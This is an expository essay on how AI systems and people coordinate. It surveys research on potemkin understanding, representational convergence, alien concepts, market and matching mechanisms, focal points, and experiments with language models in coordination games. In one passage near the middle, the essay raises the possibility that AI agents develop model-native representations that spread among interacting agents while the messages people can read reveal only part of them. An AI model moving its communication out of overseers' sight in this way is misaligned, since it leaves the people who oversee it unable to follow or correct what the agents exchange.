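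How much these differences affect coordination depends on the task. Whether people choose a place depends heavily on how pleasant or familiar it seems, and models are relatively good at judging such features. They may be worse at judging whether two people can get a sofa round the bend in a staircase, or whether a friend with a sprained ankle will take the steep path to the station. A system that expects to have such gaps can fill some of them by asking questions.

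### Definitions without applications

Teachers can test a pupil with a handful of questions because related abilities usually occur together. A child who can explain what a rhyme is, for example, can nearly always find one. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such tests are valid for a machine only if it misunderstands things in the same ways as people. If it can fail in ways no person would, answers that would prove a person's understanding may be weak evidence of the machine's. They call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

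In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce examples, and edit text to make it fit or break the definition. The failure rates were 55 per cent for recognising examples and 40 per cent for each of the other tasks. The researchers scaled these rates so that guessing counts as 100 per cent, so a rate of 55 per cent on a yes-or-no question means that roughly 27 or 28 answers in a hundred were wrong.

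These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But the argument about tests does not depend on the figures. It applies to any system that might have one ability and lack a related one in ways we don't expect, and the network that predicted orbits without finding the law of gravitation is a similar case. Students also recite definitions they cannot apply, so the difference from people is one of degree, but teachers know this and set exercises that check for it.

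Freiesleben holds that having a concept means being able to tell what it applies to and being able to use it, and that both abilities come in degrees. On his view, a good definition was never strong evidence of having the concept, and only seemed to be because people who can give one usually have the other abilities too.

A system that can define a concept but not reliably apply it could be an awkward partner in the games described earlier. It might correctly define a Nash equilibrium and then overlook that two hunters who both chase hares are in one. In ordinary conversation, people check part of an arrangement and assume the rest is understood. If somebody says "So if the café is full, I'll wait outside", her friend assumes she also knows what to do if the café is closed. With a machine, that assumption may be wrong, so he may have to check the second case separately.

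### Do capable networks converge?

All of these differences might be temporary. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some train on pictures and others on text. They reason that pictures and sentences both come from the same world, and that the more tasks a network has to do well, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

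Researchers can compare a vision network with a language model by giving the first a set of photographs and the second their captions. For each photograph and its caption, they list the *k* nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the other items with the most similar activations. The overlap is the fraction of neighbours that appear on both lists. If the two nearest neighbours of a café photograph are a restaurant and a bar, and those of its caption are a restaurant and a bookshop, the overlap is 1/2. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of pairs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand pairs.

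Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as language models became more capable, but it reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They left open whether that score indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

Researchers have also used measures of global similarity, which compare the similarities among all the items instead of only the nearest ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that size alone can inflate these scores. When networks describe each item with more numbers, chance patterns between them become more common, and on many global measures even unrelated networks score well above zero. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304,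 so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

They correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. This shows what score to expect when there is no relation. If *c* is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, a raw score *s* above it becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and any lower score becomes zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

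After this calibration, most of the apparent growth in global similarity disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to which.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures are sensitive to them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It links all the items with the shortest possible set of connections and counts the links that two networks share. After calibration, this measure also kept rising with capability. The trend weakened when the shared links also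 had to match in length.

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues challenge both revisions. They point out that about 88 per cent of the links shared between the vision and language networks they studied join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that the calibration can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 in a global measure into a falling one of −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual networks, without knowing how similar any two networks were. When they compared networks at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

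Shi and colleagues also defend the evidence about neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reported that the overlap between networks' nearest neighbours collapses when researchers use much larger collections of items. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a change of scale. The ten nearest items out of a thousand may be cafés in general, but the ten nearest out of a million may be cafés with the same striped awning. Two networks can agree on the broader grouping without agreeing on the narrower one.

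Agreement about near neighbours is therefore the best-supported part of the hypothesis, and it would help with some coordination problems. If the café is closed and both friends go to the most similar place, they only need to agree on which place that is. But if that place is twenty minutes further away, each friend has to judge whether the similarity is worth the walk, which depends on how similar the places are as well as on how they rank.

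The hypothesis also faces a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similarity between networks does not show what either of them represents. The argument draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, in which case the horse causes an error, or it could represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, in which case there is no error. A record of when the state occurs cannot settle this, and finding the same state in a second network only adds another such record. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for, which researchers can investigate by tracing how the network works.

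They also note that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that networks trained on large collections of data develop similar useful structures. The data come mostly from people, who choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, so networks may agree partly because they have all learned from human choices. This would weaken the claim about reality, but it would help with coordination, where a system needs to know how people group things whether or not the grouping is the best one.

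### Concepts that no human could grasp

Neural networks might all converge on a model of the world that people cannot understand. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where lifespans are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances. The factor may be a disease that lacks a name, but it may also cut across categories such as disease and violence, in which case we would not know what sort of thing to look for.

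In this case we at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, and we might learn the category from examples. We don't have that help in the second case, where a system draws maps and may redesign how it draws them. It gradually adopts stranger projections, mixes distance with time and politics, and makes the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Eventually people might not recognise its products as maps, however accurate they were.

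Cappelen and Dever argue that a language model may not share our concepts even though it writes in English. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk, because the system could be using our words for a category of its own. This possibility is hard to rule out, although a category that never led to different predictions from ours would be harmless in practice.

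They suggest two ways to communicate when exact translation fails. Bridging means finding a concept of ours that does a similar job. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their meanings differ slightly, but a listener who treats one as the other will rarely go wrong. Integration means taking up the foreign concept by joining in its use. The grandmasters did something like this when they learned from AlphaZero's solutions without receiving a definition.

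Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that affect a machine's behaviour and that people could never understand, even with effort and good explanations. They conjecture that neural networks contain few or no alien concepts that matter. Under the strong form of their "principle of explanatory optimism", people could understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Under the weak form, people could understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true. They defend the conjecture as an assumption that researchers studying the inner workings of networks have to make, because their research could not get far if it were false.

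*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the chess study, described AlphaZero's new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But the researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn from a small set of examples, and the grandmasters improved on just 8 of those 13 concepts. The results suggest that people can learn some of what a machine has discovered. They provide little evidence about the concepts that were filtered out, many of which may have been useless rather than beyond human understanding.

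*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that researchers should look for alien concepts directly. Most current methods start from a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and search for it inside the network, so they tend to find what people already have words for. The paper separates identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers could find an internal pattern, intervene on it, and study it under a label or a set of coordinates without being able to say what it stands for.

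Part of Pierucci and colleagues' case is mathematical. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but a continuous space of activations has too many properties to fit on any such list, so some properties have no description. This result applies to an idealised space, whereas a real computer stores each activation with limited precision and has only finitely many states. It also doesn't show which properties a trained network uses, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of alien concepts in actual models is an empirical question.

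A person can sometimes coordinate with a system whose concepts she could never grasp. If it sorts evenings by a quality that people have no name for and predicts that her friend will go to the station tonight, she only needs to know the location. But she would have to trust the prediction based on the system's record, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi say of predictions that come without explanations, and she could not tell when the quality had stopped being relevant to where her friend goes.

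AI systems that deal mainly with each other might need human concepts less. Pierucci and colleagues warn that representations native to the models might spread and stabilise among interacting agents, while the messages people can read reveal only part of them. They present this as a possibility, not something anyone has observed. If it happened, two machines could reliably choose the same meeting place for a reason neither could explain to people who had chosen a different one.

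## What coordination problems require of those who solve them

A machine's different picture of the world matters more when a task requires more understanding of the world. Some coordination problems require very little understanding, because the participants follow rules that lead to a good joint outcome even if none of them knows how.

### Traders who choose at random

In a market, goods should go from the people who can supply them most cheaply to the people who value them most, but each trader knows only her own costs or values. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, asked how much intelligence traders need to achieve this. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the set-up. Six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good in a continuous double auction, where anyone could call out a price at any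 time and a sale took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's offer.

The traders were business students in some markets and, in others, computer programs that picked prices between 1 and 200 at random and never learned. Some of these programs could pick any price in that range, while others could not bid more than the good was worth to them or offer it for less than it cost them.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gain divided by the largest gain possible. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five at a cost of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible gain is 15, which comes from three sales that pair 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5. If the sales instead pair 10 with 9, 8 with 7 and so on down the list, nobody loses money,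 but the total gain is only 5 and efficiency is 33 per cent. Avoiding losses therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

Yet the constrained random traders reached an efficiency of about 99 per cent, the same as the students, while the unconstrained ones reached at most about 90 per cent. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the constrained strategy took one line of code, and that he and Gode assumed an error had produced the result and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

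Part of the explanation is that higher bids take priority. Suppose one unit is for sale, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at some lower amount β. If everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, the highest bid from the crowd will be very close to β, so the first buyer wins with probability 1 − β. Expected efficiency is then (1 − β) × 1 + β × β, which has a minimum of 3/4 at β = 1/2. The expected loss is small when β is low, because the others rarely win, and when β is close to 1, because little is lost if they do. Sunder gives the same lower bound of 75 per cent for this rule, and says that letting sellers name prices too raises it to 81 per cent.

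Gode and Sunder treated the constraint as something the market imposes, but Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that no market organiser could enforce it, since the organiser does not know what the good is worth to each buyer. The constraint describes how sensible traders behave. Tubaro likewise concludes that the constrained random traders have more than zero intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that these traders' prices converged. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that used past bids and offers to estimate which prices others would accept.

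Even when programs trade at random, prices drift towards the predicted level during a trading period, because the traders with most to gain tend to trade first and leave, which narrows the range of prices the rest can agree on. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) removed this effect in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*. Whenever a sale used up a buyer's value or a seller's cost, their software passed it to another participant, so the range never narrowed. Prices still converged when people traded, but not when random programs did.

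Traders need to learn something from each other's behaviour to settle on a stable price. But in Gode and Sunder's markets, most of the goods went to the right people even when each trader knew only what the good was worth to her.

### Matching students to colleges

A well-chosen procedure can also spare people from having to predict each other. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962, Gale and Shapley (2013) observe that a college ordinarily has to guess where else its applicants have applied, how they rank those colleges and which of those colleges will admit them. Their procedure makes these guesses unnecessary. Suppose three colleges have one place each, and the students and colleges rank each other as follows.

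| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | North | South | West |
| **Ben** | North | West | South |
| **Carla** | South | North | West |
| **North** | Carla | Ben | Ana |
| **South** | Ana | Carla | Ben |
| **West** | Ana | Ben | Carla |

Each student applies to their favourite college. Each college provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice.

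1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Carla applies to South. North keeps Ben and rejects Ana.
2. Ana applies to South, which prefers her to Carla and rejects Carla.
3. Carla applies to North, which prefers her to Ben and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to West, which has no other applicant. The colleges now admit the students they hold.

Ana goes to South, Ben to West and Carla to North. The outcome is stable, meaning that no student and college would both rather have each other than what they got. If the colleges had made final decisions in round one, Ana would have ended up at West, even though she and South would both have preferred each other. Waiting prevents this because a student who prefers another college to her own must already have applied there and lost out to someone the college liked better, and a college only replaces an applicant with one it prefers.

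Gale and Shapley also proved that no stable outcome would suit any student better than the one this procedure gives her. If the colleges make the offers instead, the result favours the colleges, though in this example it is the same either way. Later theorists showed that when students do the applying, no student can gain by misstating her preferences, so she doesn't need to guess what others will do.

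Not every problem has such a procedure. Gale and Shapley describe four boys who have to share two rooms. The first likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three like the fourth least. No stable arrangement exists, because whoever rooms with the fourth boy will want to leave, and one of the other two will always be willing to take him in.

### Prices without reasons

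In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued more broadly that people can coordinate without knowing the facts that make it necessary. Gjerstad and Shachat describe his question as how trade brings together the private information that buyers and sellers have about their own values and costs. Hayek's answer was that prices do this. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

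Suppose the price of tin rises from 100 to 120. A manufacturer who could use another metal at a cost equivalent to 110 will switch, while one whose best substitute would cost 150 will keep buying tin. The tin goes to the manufacturer who would find it harder to replace, even though neither knows about the other or the mine.

The price leaves out information that some users want. A manufacturer deciding whether to rebuild a factory around the substitute needs to know roughly how long the shortage will last, but a strike and an exhausted mine could produce the same price today. Prices also cannot help conserve things that nobody has to pay for, such as fish in open water.

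### Whether the designer does the understanding

One could object that all these people rely on somebody else's understanding. Gale and Shapley understood the admissions problem, so the students didn't have to. Block similarly credited the intelligence of his conversation machine's replies to its programmers. Sunder partly agrees, since he describes markets as artefacts that make up for people's cognitive limits.

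But designers understand less than this suggests. Block's programmers had to think of every reply in advance, whereas Gale and Shapley produced a rule that works for any set of rankings without knowing anything about Ana or South. People can also use good rules before anyone has explained them. According to CSU Stanislaus' *Notes On The Stable Matching Problem* (2022), Gale and Shapley didn't know that the programme that assigns new American doctors to hospitals had used a very similar procedure for a decade before their work. Hayek thought that people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it, and Sunder suggests that markets may have evolved because they helped the societies that had them.

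The objection is right that when conditions change, someone has to notice if a rule no longer fits. Sunder reports that efficiency falls when traders hold stocks of goods between several linked markets. The random traders could not have noticed this or done anything about it.

Coordination therefore doesn't require a trader in a double auction or an applicant under Gale and Shapley's procedure to anticipate what people will do. A machine without any understanding of people could fill either role. Those who design or repair the rules, and people who have no rules to follow, plausibly do need to anticipate others.

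### Choosing without a rule

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they separately name the same number from 1 to 100. Every matching pair is an equilibrium, and if both choose at random, they succeed once in a hundred times. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100. If both players chose only among these three, with equal probability, they would succeed a third of the time.

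The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. In his best-known example, from 1960, he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, though it is no better a place to stand than many others. Aharon and colleagues list some features that can make an option stand out, such as being unique, central or extreme, and add that culture matters too.

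Salience can also come from precedent. In David Lewis's account, a convention is a regularity that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because they expect others to follow it, and each prefers to follow it if the others do. Lewis also required common knowledge of all this, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Private messages cannot produce common knowledge if they might go astray. Suppose Ana emails Ben that the café is closed and that she will wait at the station. She doesn't know whether he has read it. If he replies, he doesn't know whether she has read his reply, and if she writes again, she doesn't know whether he has read that email. If they had stood together in front of the "closed" sign, they would have had common knowledge of the closure immediately. For Lewis, it is enough that the sign gives both of them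 a reason to believe each step in an endless series (Ana knows, Ben knows that Ana knows, and so on). He did not suppose that anyone thinks through all the steps. In practice, people act on less than common knowledge, and most friends would be satisfied with a single reply.

### Two explanations of focal points

One explanation for why rational players choose options that stand out is that they reason about each other's reasoning. In cognitive hierarchy theory, the simplest players choose whatever appeals to them, players at the next level choose the best response to the simplest, and those at higher levels respond to a mixture of the types below them. On this view, focal points start as ordinary preferences, and each further level of reasoning amplifies them.

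The other explanation is team reasoning. A player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" She looks for the rule that would work best if both players followed it, and then does her part.

Suppose two friends would each get 2 from meeting at the café, 1 from meeting at the station, and nothing if they miss each other. Individual reasoning alone makes it hard to justify the obvious choice, the café, because each friend should go there if the other will, and the same is true of the station. A cognitive hierarchy avoids this circularity by assuming that the simplest player chooses at random. Going to the café is then worth 1 on average and going to the station 1/2, so anyone responding to that player goes to the café. Team reasoning selects the café without this assumption, because the rule "both go to the café" is better for the pair.

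The two theories can also give different predictions. For example, two players might have to choose a meeting place from three pleasant cafés and a cemetery. If people's tastes in cafés are evenly divided, players who start from those tastes have no reason to expect one café over another and will meet about a third of the time. Players who reason as a team can notice that the rule "go to the odd one out" fits only one place, and both go to the cemetery, though neither would have chosen it for its own sake.

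Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested the theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in experiments published in 2010. They asked some participants to pick an option, some to guess what another person would pick, and some to coordinate. The Amsterdam results supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon and colleagues' analysis of the Amsterdam answers shows why they look like team reasoning. People tended to favour extreme options when picking or guessing, but when trying to coordinate they moved towards an odd one out and matched more often. People probably use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the situation.

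On either account, the players need something in common. Two team reasoners who describe the options differently will see different options as the odd one out. If one sorts places by what they sell and the other by their distance from a tram stop, they could both follow the same rule perfectly and never meet.

### A useful mistake about the meeting place

Players can coordinate using a shared belief even if it is false. Suppose two new members of a walking club both believe that the club usually meets at the station, when it has always met at the café. They arrange to go for a walk by themselves but don't say where to meet. Each goes to the station, expecting the other to do the same, and they meet there.

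Now suppose one of them learns the truth on Friday evening. If she goes to the café, they miss each other, so correcting her mistake has made her worse at coordinating with him. She can avoid this only by also realising that he still holds the mistaken belief and will go to the station. An AI system with more accurate information than the people it deals with is often in her position. An accurate model of the town won't help it coordinate with them unless it also has information about what they get wrong.

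The false belief works because each correctly expects the other to go to the station. Even their reasons for expecting this can be mistaken. He might wrongly think, for example, that she is going because she loves trains. But if both were wrong about whether the station exists, they couldn't meet there. Their beliefs can be false only where the success of the meeting does not depend on them. After a few more Saturdays, the station will be the usual meeting place, at least for these two.

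### Agreeing to catch too many fish

How fast fish reproduce does not depend on what people believe about them. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and after each monthly catch the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. Starting from a full lake, the boats can catch 50 tonnes every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. But suppose everyone believes that the lake can support a monthly catch of 60 tonnes, and keeps to it exactly. The first catch leaves 40 tonnes, which grow to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40, too little for a third catch of 60.

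| Agreed catch | Stock before each catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100, 100, 100, … | The catch can continue |
| 51 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | The sixth catch is impossible |
| 60 | 100, 80, 40 | The third catch is impossible |

The boats in the bottom row coordinate perfectly. They have common knowledge of the limit, they trust each other and nobody cheats, but their shared model is wrong, so the limit is too high. Even one tonne too much ruins them if they don't correct it, because the shortfall more than doubles every month. The error is also hard to spot early, since a drop from 100 to 98 tonnes could easily be a counting mistake. If they notice in time, they can recover. For example, boats that find 80 tonnes before the second catch could take only 30, and the stock would return to 100.

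An accurate model is not enough either. Suppose five captains know that the lake's limit is 50 tonnes a month and agree to take 10 tonnes each. If one takes 11, the total is 51, and the lake fails in the sixth month. A captain who plans to leave after the fifth month gains 5 tonnes and bears none of the loss. She knows she can leave before the lake fails because she understands it as well as the others do. They need some way to detect or punish overfishing, or good grounds to trust her.

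Prices could solve part of the problem. If an authority issued a permit for each tonne of fish and let the boats trade them, the permits would tend to go to the boats that could fish most cheaply. The captains wouldn't need to know how fish breed, but the authority still would, because it has to decide how many permits to issue. If it issued 60 a month, the market would distribute them efficiently, but the fish would eventually run out.

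### What each task requires

These cases suggest a way to sort the jobs people propose for AI systems. The table shows each task in its simplest form, but many real jobs combine several tasks.

| Task | What people must share | What must be accurate | Where incentives or trust come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A way of singling out one option | Each player's expectation of the other's choice | Hardly at all, if both only want to match |
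| Sustaining cooperation | An idea of what counts as keeping the agreement | The agreement's consequences, and the record of who kept it | Throughout, since each may gain by cheating |
| Predicting people | Nothing, if they never learn of the prediction | The forecast, including the effects of people's false beliefs | As part of what has to be predicted |
| Mediating | A proposal that both sides read in the same way | The estimate of what each side would accept | In whether they tell the mediator the truth |
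| Designing rules | Rules that participants read in the same way | The designer's model of how people will respond and of any resource involved | In whether following the rules is worthwhile |

A predictor has the most freedom to think differently from people. A player in a matching game has less, but it needs to know almost nothing except what its partner finds obvious. Sustaining cooperation and designing rules can depend on facts that agreement won't change, as in the fishery example.

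Mediation is difficult for a different reason. Suppose a seller would accept 90 for a boat and a buyer would pay 100, so any price in between would suit them both. Each hopes for a better deal, so the seller tells the mediator 96 and the buyer says 94. A mediator that takes them at their word will conclude that no deal is possible. To find one, it has to estimate how much each is exaggerating, or give them a reason to stop.

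## Language models as players in coordination games

Experiments in which language models play games or work together show how often they coordinate, but a low score can have several causes. The players may have misjudged the situation or each other, or one may have failed to pass on something the other needed. Anyone who blames a failure on a poor understanding of the world has to rule out the other causes.

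### Pick, guess and coordinate

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley's team had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set had 14 questions, and each question came with three instructions. Under "pick", a player chooses an option and gets its points whatever anyone else does. Under "guess", the player has to name the option a partner chose. Under "coordinate", both players get the points only if they choose the same option. The researchers told the models that their partner was another language model.

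They measured agreement with the coordination index, Σ *m*(*m* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of players and *m* is the number who chose each option. This is the probability that two players drawn at random chose the same option. Suppose ten players choose among five options, and six take the first, three the second and one the third. The ten players form 90 ordered pairs, of which 6 × 5 = 30 agree on the first option and 3 × 2 = 6 on the second. The index is therefore 36/90, or 0.4. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised score of 2.0. On this scale, random choice would average 1 and full agreement would give 5.

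The table gives average normalised scores. Each model column pools the answers of several large models from one family.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
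| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' biggest advantage over people is under "pick", where nothing rewards agreement, because related models tend to give similar answers while people's tastes differ. When the instruction changes from "pick" to "coordinate", people's scores rise by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but neither model family gains more than 0.29. Much of the models' success therefore comes from the similarity of their answers, and relatively little from the instruction to coordinate.

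When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, the models remained competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". They write that people also beat the single families there, although Llama is ahead in the family scores above. The human advantage is therefore clearest when the models differ from one another.

### Florida or Ontario

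The index counts agreement on any option, so two groups can get the same score while choosing different things. One Nottingham question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. The models tended to choose the first option listed. When the researchers recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models scored 2.86, but mostly by choosing Ontario, the only option outside the United States. If a person and a model had each chosen their own group's favourite, they would have failed to coordinate.

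Other questions revealed similar differences. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people mostly chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. Offered the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. The models had the relevant facts about geography and arithmetic but gave weight to features that few people would think of.

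Aharon and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.2, to sort the answers by what made them stand out, and compared people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B mostly chose central options, while people used several kinds of cue. This comparison depends on which options GPT-5.2 classed as central, and it isn't obvious which prizes in a list are central.

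GPT-oss did not clearly improve when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to medium or high, and it sometimes did worse. The model often wrote an elaborate argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. In a game like this, further thought produces more reasons to favour one option or another, but it helps only if it leads to a reason that the partner also finds compelling.

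A cultural prompt, which told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, worked better. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night in nearly all cases on a question about times of the week, as most people had, and scored 4.74. Across all the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, Llama rose to 2.66 and Qwen to 2.31, both above people's 2.18. But the prompt did not improve results on the question about Florida. With high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B also used it to justify choosing 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

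The prompt mentioned culture and also changed the partner, which the original instructions had described as another language model. Either change, or both, may have caused the improvement. The original results are also not direct evidence of a poor model of people, because a language model told that it is playing another model has no particular reason to choose Florida.

Aharon and colleagues also combined the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B. Under the original "coordinate" instruction in Nottingham, the mixed group scored 0.87 less than people alone, or about 1.31 instead of 2.18. If the group was half people and half model, about a quarter of its pairs were two people, a quarter were two runs of the model, and half were one of each. The model's pairs should average at least 1, the score expected from random choice, because no pattern of choices is expected to match less often. The mixed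 pairs can then have averaged at most about 1.03, hardly better than chance. With the culture prompt, the loss shrank to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam. The model could get closer to human choices once it was told whom it was playing, but a substantial gap remained in Nottingham.

### Sharing out a board

Aharon and colleagues also used the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board that also holds several discs. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If they assign a disc to the same square, that square's owner gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both players lose 20 per cent of its value. For a disc worth 3, one player gets 3 and the other nothing if they agree, and each loses 0.6 if they disagree.

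The researchers paired different strategies with the recorded choices of university students. The table shows the two players' combined payoff across all the games for each strategy the first player used.

| First player | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Language model | 60.8 |
| Student | 51.5 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer square | 65.6 |
| Program that claims every disc | 26.4 |

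When paired with a student, the model did better than another student did, but worse than a one-line rule about distance. The rule contains no information about the partner. It works because many students evidently divided the board in a similar way, so a player could reach a good joint result just by dividing it the same way.

### Playing against a copy

Two copies of the same model have an advantage over strangers because each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on single-round games without messages. They told each copy that the others were running the same model. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which they all behave alike, 1 means the best joint outcome, and −1 means the worst. In the café and station game, friends who toss coins have an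 average combined payoff of 1, which scores 0, and the best possible payoff is 2, which scores 1. Copies that met three times in four would average 1.5, for a score of 0.5.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, including simple matching and the stag hunt, but between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared benefit.

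Any score above 0 in the prisoner's dilemma is surprising, since defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does. One explanation is superrationality, the idea that a player who is sure its partner will reason exactly as it does can ignore the outcomes where they choose differently. Such a player cooperates because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. But a model that tended to cooperate with everyone would get the same scores.

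Being alike is a handicap when players need to choose differently, as when two people meet in a doorway and one has to go first. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in games of this kind, where tossing coins would have scored 0, because the copies kept making the same choice. An accurate model of the partner isn't enough here, because knowing that the other copy reasons the same way doesn't tell either copy which of them should go first. They need some difference between them that they can use to assign roles. GPT-5.6 Luna did well in these games, possibly because one copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which let them use a rule like "Player 1 goes first".

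Sinishaw and colleagues also tested games between two teams of two or three agents. With two actions to choose from, the best models beat the equilibrium in most of the games, but with three actions, nearly every model fell below it in nearly every game. In the matching game, for example, Gemma 4 e4B fell from 0.13 to −0.12. The researchers suggest that the agents had too many possibilities to consider. A team of three can split between two actions in four ways, but among three actions in ten ways. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of the cost, so these results cover only open models with up to 14 billion weights.

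### Two halves of a puzzle

In most real work, partners can talk. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much worse two models perform when they have to exchange information. They designed 32 puzzles, such as mazes and seating plans, that were meant to be easy for one model with all the information. They then gave half the information to each of two copies and let them exchange messages. The "collaboration tax" is the score of one copy with all the information minus the pair's score. If a model scores 0.90 alone and 0.72 as a pair, the tax is 0.18, or 20 per cent of its solo score.

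The weakest of the eleven models were roughly half as successful in pairs as alone, while the success of the strongest fell much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on puzzles like the seating plan. For all eleven, success fell the most on spatial puzzles, where partners have to agree on how to describe positions.

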